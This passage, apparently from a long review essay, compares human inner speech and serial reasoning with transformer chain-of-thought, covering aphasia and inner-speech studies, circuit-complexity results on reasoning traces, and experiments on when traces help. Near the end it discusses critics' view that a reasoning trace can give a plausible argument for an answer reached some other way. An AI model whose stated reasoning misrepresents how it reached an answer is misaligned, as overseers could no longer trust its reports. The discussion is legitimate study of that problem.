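In the memory task, participants saw five words and typed them in order. In the rhyming task, they saw two pictures and judged whether their names rhymed, as "bone" and "cone" do. They also switched between adding 3 and subtracting 3, and judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

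| | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling judged correctly | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling judged correctly | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct answers when switching without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |

The groups differed reliably in memory and rhyming, but not in switching. They also did not differ on the silhouettes, where both groups were slower to tell apart two animals of the same kind. Nedergaard and Lupyan had thought that silently naming the animals might cause this delay.

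People with less inner speech did worse on tasks that required remembering words or comparing their sounds, and about as well as others on tasks where words were optional. The switching result seems to conflict with the suppression experiments, but people can find substitutes for inner speech. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped with the index finger for one operation and the middle finger for the other. Someone suddenly prevented from using inner speech, as in the suppression experiments, has had no time to develop such a habit.

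Poor verbal memory might lead people to use less inner speech, rather than result from it. There is some evidence against this: the gap between the groups disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during the memory and rhyming tasks, which suggests that the speech itself helped. However, only 13 people in the low group talked aloud in the memory task, and they chose to do so. The study could also detect only fairly large differences, so it does not rule out a small disadvantage in switching.

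Questionnaires are a doubtful guide to how often people talk to themselves. Descriptive experience sampling is meant to be more accurate. A beeper sounds at random moments during the day, the person notes what was in their mind just before it, and an interviewer later helps them describe it. When Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt did this with 30 students in 2008, about a quarter of the moments included inner speech. In about a fifth, the student was thinking something definite without words or images. People are often not solving problems when the beeper sounds, so inner speech could be more common during hard reasoning. Even so, the results make it unlikely that all conscious thought is verbal.

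Nobody has settled whether some people have no inner speech at all. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (Lind, 2025) accepts the differences on the memory and rhyming tasks but calls the conclusion that some people entirely lack inner speech unfounded. *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (Hurlburt, 2026) points out that both sides rely on findings from experience sampling. Hurlburt argues that the method's aim of describing experience faithfully matters because anendophasia is something people experience, not a theoretical construct. Comparing people with more and less inner speech helps show what it does, even if everyone has some.

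### A bottleneck without words

If people can reason in steps without sentences, something other than language must be able to put the steps in order. Experiments in which people do two simple tasks at nearly the same time suggest one candidate.

Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, taught 26 people to respond to eight sounds by looking at eight different places, and to eight colours by pressing eight different buttons, so the two tasks used different senses and muscles. When the second signal came 1.5 seconds after the first, people responded to it in 1.072 seconds, about as fast as when they did that task alone. When it came only 0.3 seconds after the first, they took 1.607 seconds, but their response to the first signal was almost unaffected. Earlier studies had found that such delays persist even when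 people are paid for doing both tasks at once, so the delays do not seem to be a matter of choice.

The researchers scanned the whole brain about five times a second and trained a program to recognise, from the pattern of activity, which sound or colour a person was responding to. In the part of the brain that processes sound, information about the sound appeared without delay even when the sound came second. In the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of difficult task, information about the second task peaked about 0.7 seconds later than when people did that task alone. In people whose second response was more delayed, this activity tended to start later (a correlation of 0.44), but not to peak later.

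People processed the signals in parallel but chose the responses one at a time. The queue for choosing responses was in the multiple-demand network, which according to Fedorenko and colleagues does not respond to language. This counts against the idea that people silently recited rules about which finger to use, which would have fit Smolensky's explanation that the language system carries out one instruction at a time.

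Choosing a button is much simpler than reasoning, and the two tasks were unrelated. *The Brain's Router* describes a computer model of the primate brain that could connect such tasks to reasoning. In the model, many specialised processors work in parallel, but linking them into a new sequence takes 100 to 500 milliseconds a step and ties up shared resources. The same limit would then apply to two competing tasks and to the successive steps of one unfamiliar task, with or without words.

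Kean and colleagues found that the multiple-demand network responded strongly when people looked for number rules and solved the pattern puzzles, so it may well help to order those kinds of reasoning. It did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, and syllogisms engaged different frontal and parietal areas. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) also links deduction to areas outside the left-sided language network, based on the effects of brain damage. There may be no single place where all reasoning becomes serial.

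### Medium, tool or report

Serial reasoning does not consist of language, at least in adults and for the kinds of reasoning that researchers have tested. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. The reply draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and it needs to explain patients like S.A. and G.S. One possible explanation is that a hidden, language-like system survives in these patients, but such a system would not be the inner speech that Dennett and Frankish describe.

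Language seems to speed up learning to reason without being essential to it. The cases of S.A. and G.S. can't show whether people need language to learn to reason, because both had decades of language before they lost it. The question matters for Dennett's theory, which is about habits that people acquire through talk. The best evidence comes from deaf children whose parents do not sign and who may grow up for years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delay may come partly from lacking words to think with and partly from missing what other people could have told them, and the two effects are hard to separate.

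Inner speech sometimes does more than report thinking. If it only reported thinking, that would not explain why talking aloud closed the gap in memory and rhyming, or why suppressing inner speech disrupts switching between tasks when there is no cue. Some sentences may only report thinking, though, since people sometimes explain their choices with reasons that played no part in them.

The evidence best supports the claim that language is a tool that people can often replace. Kean and colleagues accept that words can help by holding part of a calculation so that the brain does not have to, but they say the same of digits and diagrams. G.S. could show a rule he had found by drawing it, and someone multiplying 23 by 14 can write "92" under "230" without forming a sentence. We don't know whether words work better than other symbols, and Kean and colleagues say that finding out would take careful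 comparisons.

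## What does a transformer gain by reasoning in steps?

When people write "92" under "230", they no longer have to remember the 92. A transformer that writes "92" also gets to do more serial computation. A forward pass is serial only across its layers, so the fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A longer input gives the model more positions to process in parallel but does not lengthen that sequence.

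Reading from the cache doesn't make the chain of computation longer than the stack of layers, because a later position reads in layer 11 what an earlier one computed in layer 10, so the information only moves up. Only a written token can carry the result of one pass back to the first layer, where the next pass can put it through every layer again. In a model with 80 layers, a chain that runs through 100 written tokens can be up to 8,000 layers long.

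### Five balls

Suppose balls 1 to 5 lie in order, and somebody makes three swaps:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 12345 |
| 1 and 3 | 32145 |
| 2 and 5 | 35142 |
| 3 and 4 | 35412 |

A model that has only the list of swaps can work backwards to find which ball ends up in position 4. The third swap moved that ball from position 3 to position 4, the second did not touch position 3, and the first moved the ball from position 1 to position 3, so it is ball 1. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

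If the model has already written 35142, it can read off the ball in position 3 without going back through the first two swaps. Similarly, it could use 32145 to write 35142 without going back to the first swap. When every state is written down, the chain of lookups for the thousandth swap is no longer than for the second.

Three swaps would be easy for a single pass. For longer lists, the model can combine the first swap with the second into one rearrangement while it combines the third with the fourth, and then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take about 10 rounds and a million take about 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed.

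With only two balls, the model could avoid the rounds by counting the swaps, since an even number puts both balls back where they started. Counting is not enough for five balls because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 3 and 4 before making the other two swaps gives 45132 instead of 35412.

### Two kinds of circuit

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a yes or no from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of operations that must happen in sequence. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length $n$, and study how size and depth grow with $n$.

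*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the two classes that matter most here. TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs yes if enough of them are yes, so it can count. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$.

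Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can do the counting. Nobody knows whether NC1 contains any other problems.

The ball problem is in NC1 because swaps can be combined in pairs. In 1989 David Barrington proved that the problem is also NC1-complete, meaning that a fixed-depth method for it would give one for everything in NC1. His proof converts any NC1 circuit into a long list of rearrangements of five objects. The list moves all five round a particular cycle if the circuit's answer is yes, and leaves them where they started if it is no.

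The main step is to imitate an AND gate. Suppose one list performs the rearrangement $A$ if the first input is yes and does nothing otherwise, and another list does the same with $B$ for the second input. Barrington runs the first list, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second:

$$A \; B \; A^{-1} \; B^{-1}$$

If the first input is no, only $B$ and its reverse remain, and they cancel. The same happens with $A$ if the second input is no. If both are yes, the four moves need not cancel. For example, let $A$ move objects around the positions 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let $B$ move them 1→3→5→4→2→1. An object that starts in position 1 goes to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3. Following all five objects gives a new cycle, 1→3→2→5→4→1.

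The new cycle also runs through all five positions, so it can serve as the $A$ or $B$ of another gate. The example needs five balls because with four or fewer, everything cancels if the construction is repeated enough times. A NOT gate takes only one reverse cycle at the end of a list.

Each AND makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $d$ needs at most $4^d$ rearrangements. If the depth is $c \log_2 n$, the bound is $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial. Each cycle is equivalent to four swaps, so a list of swaps is as hard as a list of cycles.

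### How much each length of trace adds

Theorems about what a transformer can compute depend on assumptions about its precision and its type of attention. Precision is the number of bits in each activation. Real models use a fixed number, often 16, but most of the theorems let it grow with the logarithm of $n$, the number of tokens in the text. That gives about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, which is enough to record a position in the text. For attention, real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. Average hard attention, which is easier to analyse, divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the rest none.

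Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results:

| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve | Precision | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without threshold gates | Fixed | Softmax or average hard |
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Logarithmic | Softmax or average hard |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 | Logarithmic | Softmax |
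| About $n$ | Everything solvable in linear time, but nothing that needs more than quadratic time | Logarithmic | Average hard |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Logarithmic | Average hard |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | Logarithmic | Softmax |

Theorists prove the limits of a transformer without a reasoning trace by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and joining the circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. Averaging the values from many positions requires threshold gates, which puts the combined circuit in TC0. This limit is exact only if the model's vectors can grow with the length of the text. If the vectors have a fixed length, a transformer may not be able to solve every problem in TC0.

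*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a logarithmic number of steps, each in TC0, can together be computed in TC0, which explains why a short trace adds so little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, such a trace might be 10 tokens long. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible traces, and a circuit can test all of them at once. For each candidate, it checks in parallel whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. It answers yes if a candidate that ends in yes passes every check. A trace of 1,000 tokens would have $2^{1000}$ candidates, far too many for a circuit of polynomial size to test.

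The proof also shows that a reader can check a trace in parallel, even though writing it has to be serial. Once all the ball states are on the page, the reader can compare all the consecutive pairs at once.

A linear number of steps is enough to track the balls, since the transformer writes five digits for each swap. It is also enough to run any algorithm that takes linear time on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer has no tape and cannot erase anything, so it writes a record of every step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the past movements to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

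Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no point beyond which longer traces stop helping. They write $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ for the problems that transformers can solve in at most a constant times $r(n)$ steps. For any reasonable $r(n)$ that is at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

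where $\subsetneq$ means that the second class contains everything in the first and something more. They assume logarithmic precision, average hard attention and a flexible form of layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a 1960s result that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. A computer can simulate $t$ steps of a transformer in time $t^3$, and a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a computer in about $t$ steps. Combining these simulations shows that transformers can solve more problems with $t^9$ steps than with $t$. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues add filler symbols to the input, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If $r$ and $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps were equally powerful, repeating this padding would extend the equality to larger and larger gaps,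 until it contradicted the result for $t$ and $t^9$.

The theorem is about how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, so it can't be used to decide how long a model should think about a particular question. For an input of 1,000 tokens, $n^{1.01}$ is only about 1,072, and the proof doesn't imply that 1,072 steps are better than 1,000.

The extra serial depth comes from feeding a result back into the model, so these gains do not depend on words. The theorems allow any finite set of symbols, and five arbitrary marks would record the balls as well as digits do. Researchers have also built language models that feed back a vector instead of a token, which gives the same extra passes through the layers. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more. Words have other advantages. Small errors in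 the activations disappear when the model picks a token, and models can learn written steps from a great deal of human text.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Some of the gain from a trace can be proved. One pass over $n$ tokens does roughly $n^2$ work, since it compares the tokens in pairs, but by the time hierarchy theorem, some problems need $n^3$. A transformer can solve these problems with a trace of polynomial length but not without one. However, this argument depends only on the amount of computation, so it would apply equally to a machine that did all its extra work in parallel.

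It is much harder to prove that a single pass fails for lack of serial order. Without a trace, models with fixed precision can solve only problems in AC0. They provably cannot solve the ball problem, even with two balls, because AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of swaps. A model with logarithmic precision may be able to count, and the argument for five balls has to rely on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. If the two classes are equal, circuits of some fixed depth can follow the balls through a list of any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

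Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu avoided the conjecture in 2024 by limiting how much information a layer can pass on. They considered a task in which a model has to apply $L$ functions in sequence, each to the result of the last. A transformer with $L$ layers fails at this if

$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads in a layer, $d$ is the length of each head's vectors and $p$ is the precision in bits. With a trace the task is easy. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, worked out when this would affect real models. For one with 28 layers, the prompt would have to have a number of tokens that is 1 followed by more than $10^{34}$ zeros. The theorem establishes that there is a real bottleneck in the design, but it cannot explain why any existing model gets a question wrong.

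*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, lists the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 as still open in August 2026 and describes how close a proof may be. In 1997 Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to tell odd from even, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth 5 that is about $n^{1.012}$, barely more than one wire per input. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every $c$ above 1, would show that TC0 and NC1 differ. The gap looks small, but TC0 circuits can probably produce output that looks random to any efficient test, and most methods of proving that circuits are weak would fail against them.

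The rush of AI proofs in the autumn of 2026 does not appear to have settled the question. In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, a separation between two classes of algebraic computation. In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year so far, but wrote that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. The same month, OpenAI proved that a circuit needs slightly more than a linear number of gates to check whether all the items in a list are different (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). That limit applies to circuits of any depth, but it can't separate TC0 from NC1, because a circuit can compare all the pairs at once in constant depth.

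Another 2026 result did remove the support for many lower bounds. In October, OpenAI used a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some of the results that depended on it, including limits on how fast an algorithm can find groups of mutually connected points in a network. The bounds on transformers given here don't assume the hypothesis. Their proofs use circuit constructions, simulations of Turing machines, the time hierarchy theorem and limits on communication between layers. The new algorithm also doesn't give a polynomial trace for 3-SAT, since it still takes more than polynomial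 time.

### When traces help

Kurtulush also tested whether the number of dependent steps in a problem predicts how much a trace helps. The experiment used three open models from 2024 and registered its hypotheses before most of the data came in. In one condition the models had to answer directly, usually in at most 32 tokens. In the other they could reason for up to 2,048. The tests were school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). Each cell gives the percentage correct without a trace and then with one:

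| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Traces helped greatly with mathematics and very little with questions that mostly test knowledge. Kurtulush had expected traces to make the knowledge questions harder, but they did not. Sprague and colleagues, whose 2025 review of more than 100 papers Kurtulush cites, found a similar pattern. On MMLU, 95% of the benefit of traces came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

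The comparison within a single test is more informative, because the problems are otherwise similar. Here are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K, by the number of calculations in the solution:

| | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trace | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| With a trace | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

The last column has only 14 problems, but the large drop between three calculations and four is based on hundreds. There was a similar decline on MATH, from 45.5% to 15.4%. Kurtulush also reports a decline on HumanEval, but those figures are hard to rely on because they imply that the model solved about 16% of the tasks directly, whereas the main results give 62.2%.

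Memorised answers could have produced some of these results, so Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the problems. Traces still improved accuracy by 60 to 65 percentage points.

The models had also learned to write out their reasoning, so requiring an immediate answer may have put them at an unfair disadvantage. But in the older paper that introduced GSM8K, even a model trained specifically to give final answers solved only 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% for a model trained to write the steps.

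Even so, the experiment can't show that serial depth is the whole explanation, because a model that writes more tokens also does more total computation. Kurtulush acknowledges that the design does not separate serial depth from total computation. The paper's complexity labels have even less support. It classes GSM8K as P-complete (among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time), but complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with input length, and GSM8K's problems take only two to eight steps. The decline in accuracy is useful evidence even if the label is wrong.

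These figures suggest that a small model can often do roughly two or three calculations in one pass, and seldom more than six. The estimates may be somewhat too high, since 32 tokens leave room to write out a step such as "230 + 92 = 322". They also come from models that are now old and small. The larger Qwen model did better without a trace than the smaller one, and much larger models can presumably chain more steps. ChatGPT-4 and GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost little accuracy on most tasks without a trace. These results don't show how many dependent steps the best models of late 2026 can manage in a single pass.

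### What training finds

The theorems are about which weights could exist, whereas an experiment tests the weights that training produced. An upper bound applies to trained transformers too, because if no transformer of a certain kind can solve a problem at every length, training can't produce one that does. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Theorists chose the weights by hand for the transformers that simulate Turing machines, and training may never arrive at anything like them.

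The same is true of the shortcut for the balls. A model with 80 layers can combine a very long list of swaps in pairs, if each round takes only a few layers. But a model that learns only from final orders isn't directly shown that it should group the swaps this way, and it may learn a rule that works only for short lists. If its training text includes the intermediate states, it only has to learn how to apply one swap. A trace can therefore make a method easier to learn even when the model has enough layers to do the whole calculation in a single pass.

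Kurtulush's results are weak evidence that training matters as much as capacity. Llama-3.1-8B can pass more information through each layer than Qwen-2.5-7B, by the measure in Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem. But without a reasoning trace, it solved 13.8% of GSM8K problems, while Qwen solved 23.1%. Kurtulush suggests that a memory-saving feature of Llama's attention may be responsible, but the two models were also trained differently, and three models are too few to identify the cause.

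The role of expressive power is clearer when a trace hurts. Qwen-2.5-7B got 74.4% of the programming tasks right when it wrote the code immediately and 45.7% when it reasoned first. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop, and the comparison is unusual because the model could write up to 256 tokens of code even in the direct condition. But a lack of expressive power cannot be the reason, because letting a transformer write more never reduces what it could compute. It could always write the same code and stop. The model did worse because of what it had learned to do with the extra steps. The same may be true of the models that did worse with a trace on tasks where thinking makes people worse.

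## How alike are the human and transformer cases?

Smolensky's employee at the coffee machine and a transformer writing a reasoning trace both run a loop. In each cycle, a parallel network produces one small result, and the next cycle starts from a situation that includes it. Dennett and Frankish describe loops of the same general shape. Here is how they compare:

| | Dennett | Smolensky | Dual-process theories | Transformer |
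|---|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the next step | Competition among specialists | Memory retrieves the rule that best fits the situation | Fast processing, according to Frankish | A forward pass gives probabilities and software draws a token |
| What carries state between steps | Brain activity, self-directed speech, paper | The pattern of activity for the current situation | Working memory | The text so far, and a cache computed from it |
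| Why one step at a time | Inner speech descends from conversation | The language system follows one instruction at a time | Working memory holds little | Software adds one token after each pass |
| Where the verbal habit comes from | Conversation, imitation and teaching | Language, and rules that a society puts into words | Culture, according to Frankish | Training on human text, often followed by reinforcement learning |
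| How slow steps become fast | Training changes connections (few details) | Following a rule adjusts the connections until they bypass it | Practised rules become Type 1 | Only through further training |

Frankish's version is the closest to a transformer. Strasser points out that it makes an artificial System 2 easier to imagine, because slow thinking no longer needs its own system. A forum post, *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, describes Type 2 processing as chaining together the outputs of simpler processes through working memory. If we replace "working memory" with "text", this nearly describes how a transformer writes a trace. But the description is loose enough to fit both cases despite some large differences between them.

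### Choosing and ordering steps

In Dennett's account, word-demons propose many phrases in parallel and one phrase wins. A forward pass similarly scores every token in the vocabulary, and software then draws one. Neither process needs an overseer who has already composed the sentence.

The units are very different, though. Dennett's candidates include whole sentences, whereas a model outputs one token per pass and needs several passes to write "23 times 4 is 92". But models sometimes plan more than one token ahead. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers traced the activations of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote a rhyming couplet. A representation of the rhyming word became active several tokens before the model wrote it, and influenced the words in between.

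People and transformers also go one step at a time for different reasons. In people the limit seems to come from the brain, since Yue and colleagues' volunteers could not choose two responses at once. In a transformer it comes from the software around the network, which developers can change. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) generalises chain of thought to a parallel form, in which a model writes several symbols at each step. Diffusion models work somewhat like this, filling in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right.

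The blog post *Dennett recants* (Conscious Entities, 2017) objects that Dennett seems to think only serial processing could produce a coherent serial stream. Diffusion models partly support this objection, because they can produce coherent sentences without writing the words in order. But Dennett had already denied that the seriality is hard-wired in *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993). His account needs only a series of winners, which a parallel process can supply.

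### Smolensky's loop, stage by stage

Suppose a user gives a language model the two rules for the coffee machine, adds that the red light is on, and asks what to do.

The employee stored the rules by changing her neural connections, whereas the model's weights stay the same and the rules remain in the prompt. The prompt is like the paper in Smolensky's 1988 account, which allowed for rules to be either in memory or on paper.

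Next, the network has to find the rule that applies. In the employee's brain, the pattern for "the red light is on" retrieves the rest of the rule. In a transformer, the query at the last position matches the keys of the relevant rule, so both systems find information by its content. But the memory in Smolensky's model completes one stored pattern, whereas attention can draw on many positions at once, so a single pass can use both rules together. His explanation of why people use one rule at a time therefore doesn't apply to transformers.

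The network then has to act on the words it has retrieved, which nobody could build a network to do in 1987. In a transformer, the trained layers turn "empty the tray" into a high probability for the token "Empty". Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, calls a network with a working rule interpreter "Smolensky's Dream" and thinks that language models have brought it within reach. He points out that developers already program chatbots roughly as Smolensky imagined, by starting the prompt with everyday English sentences about goals and roles.

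The employee keeps the rule active while she carries it out. After writing "Empty," the model needs more passes to finish the instruction, and it can reread the rule on each one. The rule's tokens therefore serve the same function as Smolensky's stable pattern, without any activity having to persist.

The match is weakest at the end of the cycle. When the employee empties the tray, she sees the machine change, and this retrieves the next rule. When the model writes "Empty the tray", the tray doesn't change. A user or a connected device has to add the new situation to the text, or the model has to write "The tray is now empty" itself. If that sentence is false, the next cycle will build on a mistake that the employee would have noticed by looking. The old sentence "The red light is on" also stays in the text, so the model has to work out that it may no longer be true.

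### What survives between steps

A person who silently says "230" in the middle of a sum has more in mind than that number. She can see the page, intends to add something next, and may feel that the number is too small. Levy and colleagues criticise the comparison of traces with a scratchpad because people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, whereas tokens are all that a model carries from one cycle to the next. In Buckner's social example, a chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but no grudge remains if somebody deletes the insult from the prompt.

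The cache does not change this, because a model can rebuild it from the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested part of this claim in six models by recomputing each layer's keys and values from the vectors that entered the layer. The results matched the cached ones exactly. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) proposes a business based on this fact, in which a publisher would run a document through a model once and sell the resulting keys and values to other users, sparing them the computation. The buyer would need exactly the same model and number format, and the software would have to give identical results every time. The changes that reading a document makes in one person's brain could not be sold this way, because they would be of no use to someone with a different brain.

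When a transformer first forms a plan for a rhyme, the plan is not in the text, so the text is an incomplete record of the processing. Yet anyone who ran the same model on the same text would get the same plan. Šekrst describes the plan as gone once the forward pass ends, which is slightly too strong, because keys and values computed from it stay in the cache and later passes can read them. A poet may also have a rhyme in mind before reaching it, but the words written so far would not recreate it in someone else, or even in the same poet a year later.

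One important exception is *Memento*, in which Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then deletes the block from the cache, and the model continues from the summaries. This resembles the mulling and self-reminding that Margolis described in people. In the training examples, the summaries reduced the reasoning from about 11,000 tokens to fewer than 2,000 on average.

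The model can still read the block while it writes the summary, so the summary's keys and values contain information that its words do not. To test whether this information mattered, Kontonis and colleagues rebuilt the cache from the summaries alone. One model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 66.1% to 50.8% accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. In another test, they put a random five-digit passcode in a block, deleted the block, and trained a simple program to read the passcode from the keys and values of later summaries. The program did better than chance even seven blocks later.

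Magarshak's lemma still holds given this result, because somebody with the deleted blocks and a record of when they disappeared could rebuild the cache, though not from the remaining text alone. A model that works this way is closer to a person, whose summary of a problem comes with traces of the thinking that led to it.

Other designs keep more of the reasoning out of the text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes models that run through their layers repeatedly before they produce any token. In *J-CoT* (2026), each cycle passes on numerical coefficients for words in the vocabulary instead of a single chosen word. A transcript would omit these states, but rerunning the model on the same prompt would recreate them if the process involved no randomness.

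Experimenters can test how a sentence affects later reasoning more easily in ordinary models than in people. If they change "92" to "82" in a trace and recompute the cache, the next pass has no stored copy of the original number, though it could work the number out again from the question. A person who mistakenly says "82" to herself may still have the right number in mind, so an experiment on inner speech can rarely separate the sentence from everything else the brain is holding.

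### Habits and practice

Children often talk to themselves aloud before they do it silently. Buckner recounts how two founders of developmental psychology, Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky, disagreed about this talk. Piaget thought it was an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and gradually turned into muttering and then into inner speech. For example, many cultures teach children to tie their shoes with a rhyme, which helps them keep the movements in order until they no longer need it. Vygotsky's account supports Dennett's view that inner speech comes from outward speech, but both could be wrong about how much inner speech contributes to thinking.

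A transformer learns in a different order from a child. A child can already see, move and want things when she begins to use words to manage these abilities. A language model usually starts by learning from text that people wrote, mostly for readers, and later training strengthens the ways of continuing text that lead to correct answers. Its reasoning trace did not begin as a way of coordinating abilities the model already had, though it may read like inner speech.

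Language and reasoning can also occur separately in people, as the patients with aphasia show. A transformer, by contrast, uses the same kind of forward pass to produce a reasoning trace, an answer or a poem. Levy and colleagues distinguish the trace from the answer by how developers train them. The answer has to satisfy a reader or a checking program, while the trace, in some training methods, only has to help produce a good answer.

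This may be why models sometimes deliberate when there is nothing to work out. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested a reasoning model on sentences that people find confusing, including comparative illusions such as "More people have been to Berlin than I have", which sounds fine until you try to say what it means. The model wrote longer traces for these than for ordinary control sentences, as one would expect if it shared the human difficulty. But its traces for the ordinary sentences were most often about 1,000 tokens long, and many were about 3,000. People hardly deliberate about ordinary sentences, so the longer traces for confusing ones are weak evidence that the two processes are alike.

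The two cases differ more clearly in the effects of practice. In Smolensky's account, following a rule also trains the connections that will replace it. A half-trained person may do some steps directly and still have to recall the rules for others. A transformer's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If it works out 23 times 14 a thousand times in a conversation, it may reuse the earlier answers in the text, but a new conversation starts with the same weights.

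Further training can have an effect like practice. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and two colleagues trained a small model to multiply with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. By the end, the model could multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. Training can also add a slow habit. Kontonis and colleagues found that about 30,000 examples were enough to teach models to summarise their own reasoning. In both cases researchers chose the examples and decided when the weights would change, whereas Smolensky's learner is trained by using the rules.

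### Explaining after the fact

Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients like the one in Dennett's pencil anecdote. In a well-known case that Šekrst describes, researchers showed the word "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and started walking and, when asked why, said something like "I wanted to get a drink". The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the instruction and made up a plausible reason.

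Gazzaniga concluded that everyone has an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that fits events into a story. His conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because most people still have the connection that the surgeons cut. Better evidence about ordinary people comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Some of their explanations may have been incomplete rather than false. If the last pair they handled did feel softer to them, then "it felt softer" was true but left out why it felt that way.

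Critics similarly object that a reasoning trace can give a plausible argument for an answer the model reached in some other way. The comparison with people is fair in one respect, since a fluent explanation from a person or a model is poor evidence of its own accuracy. It is misleading in two other respects.

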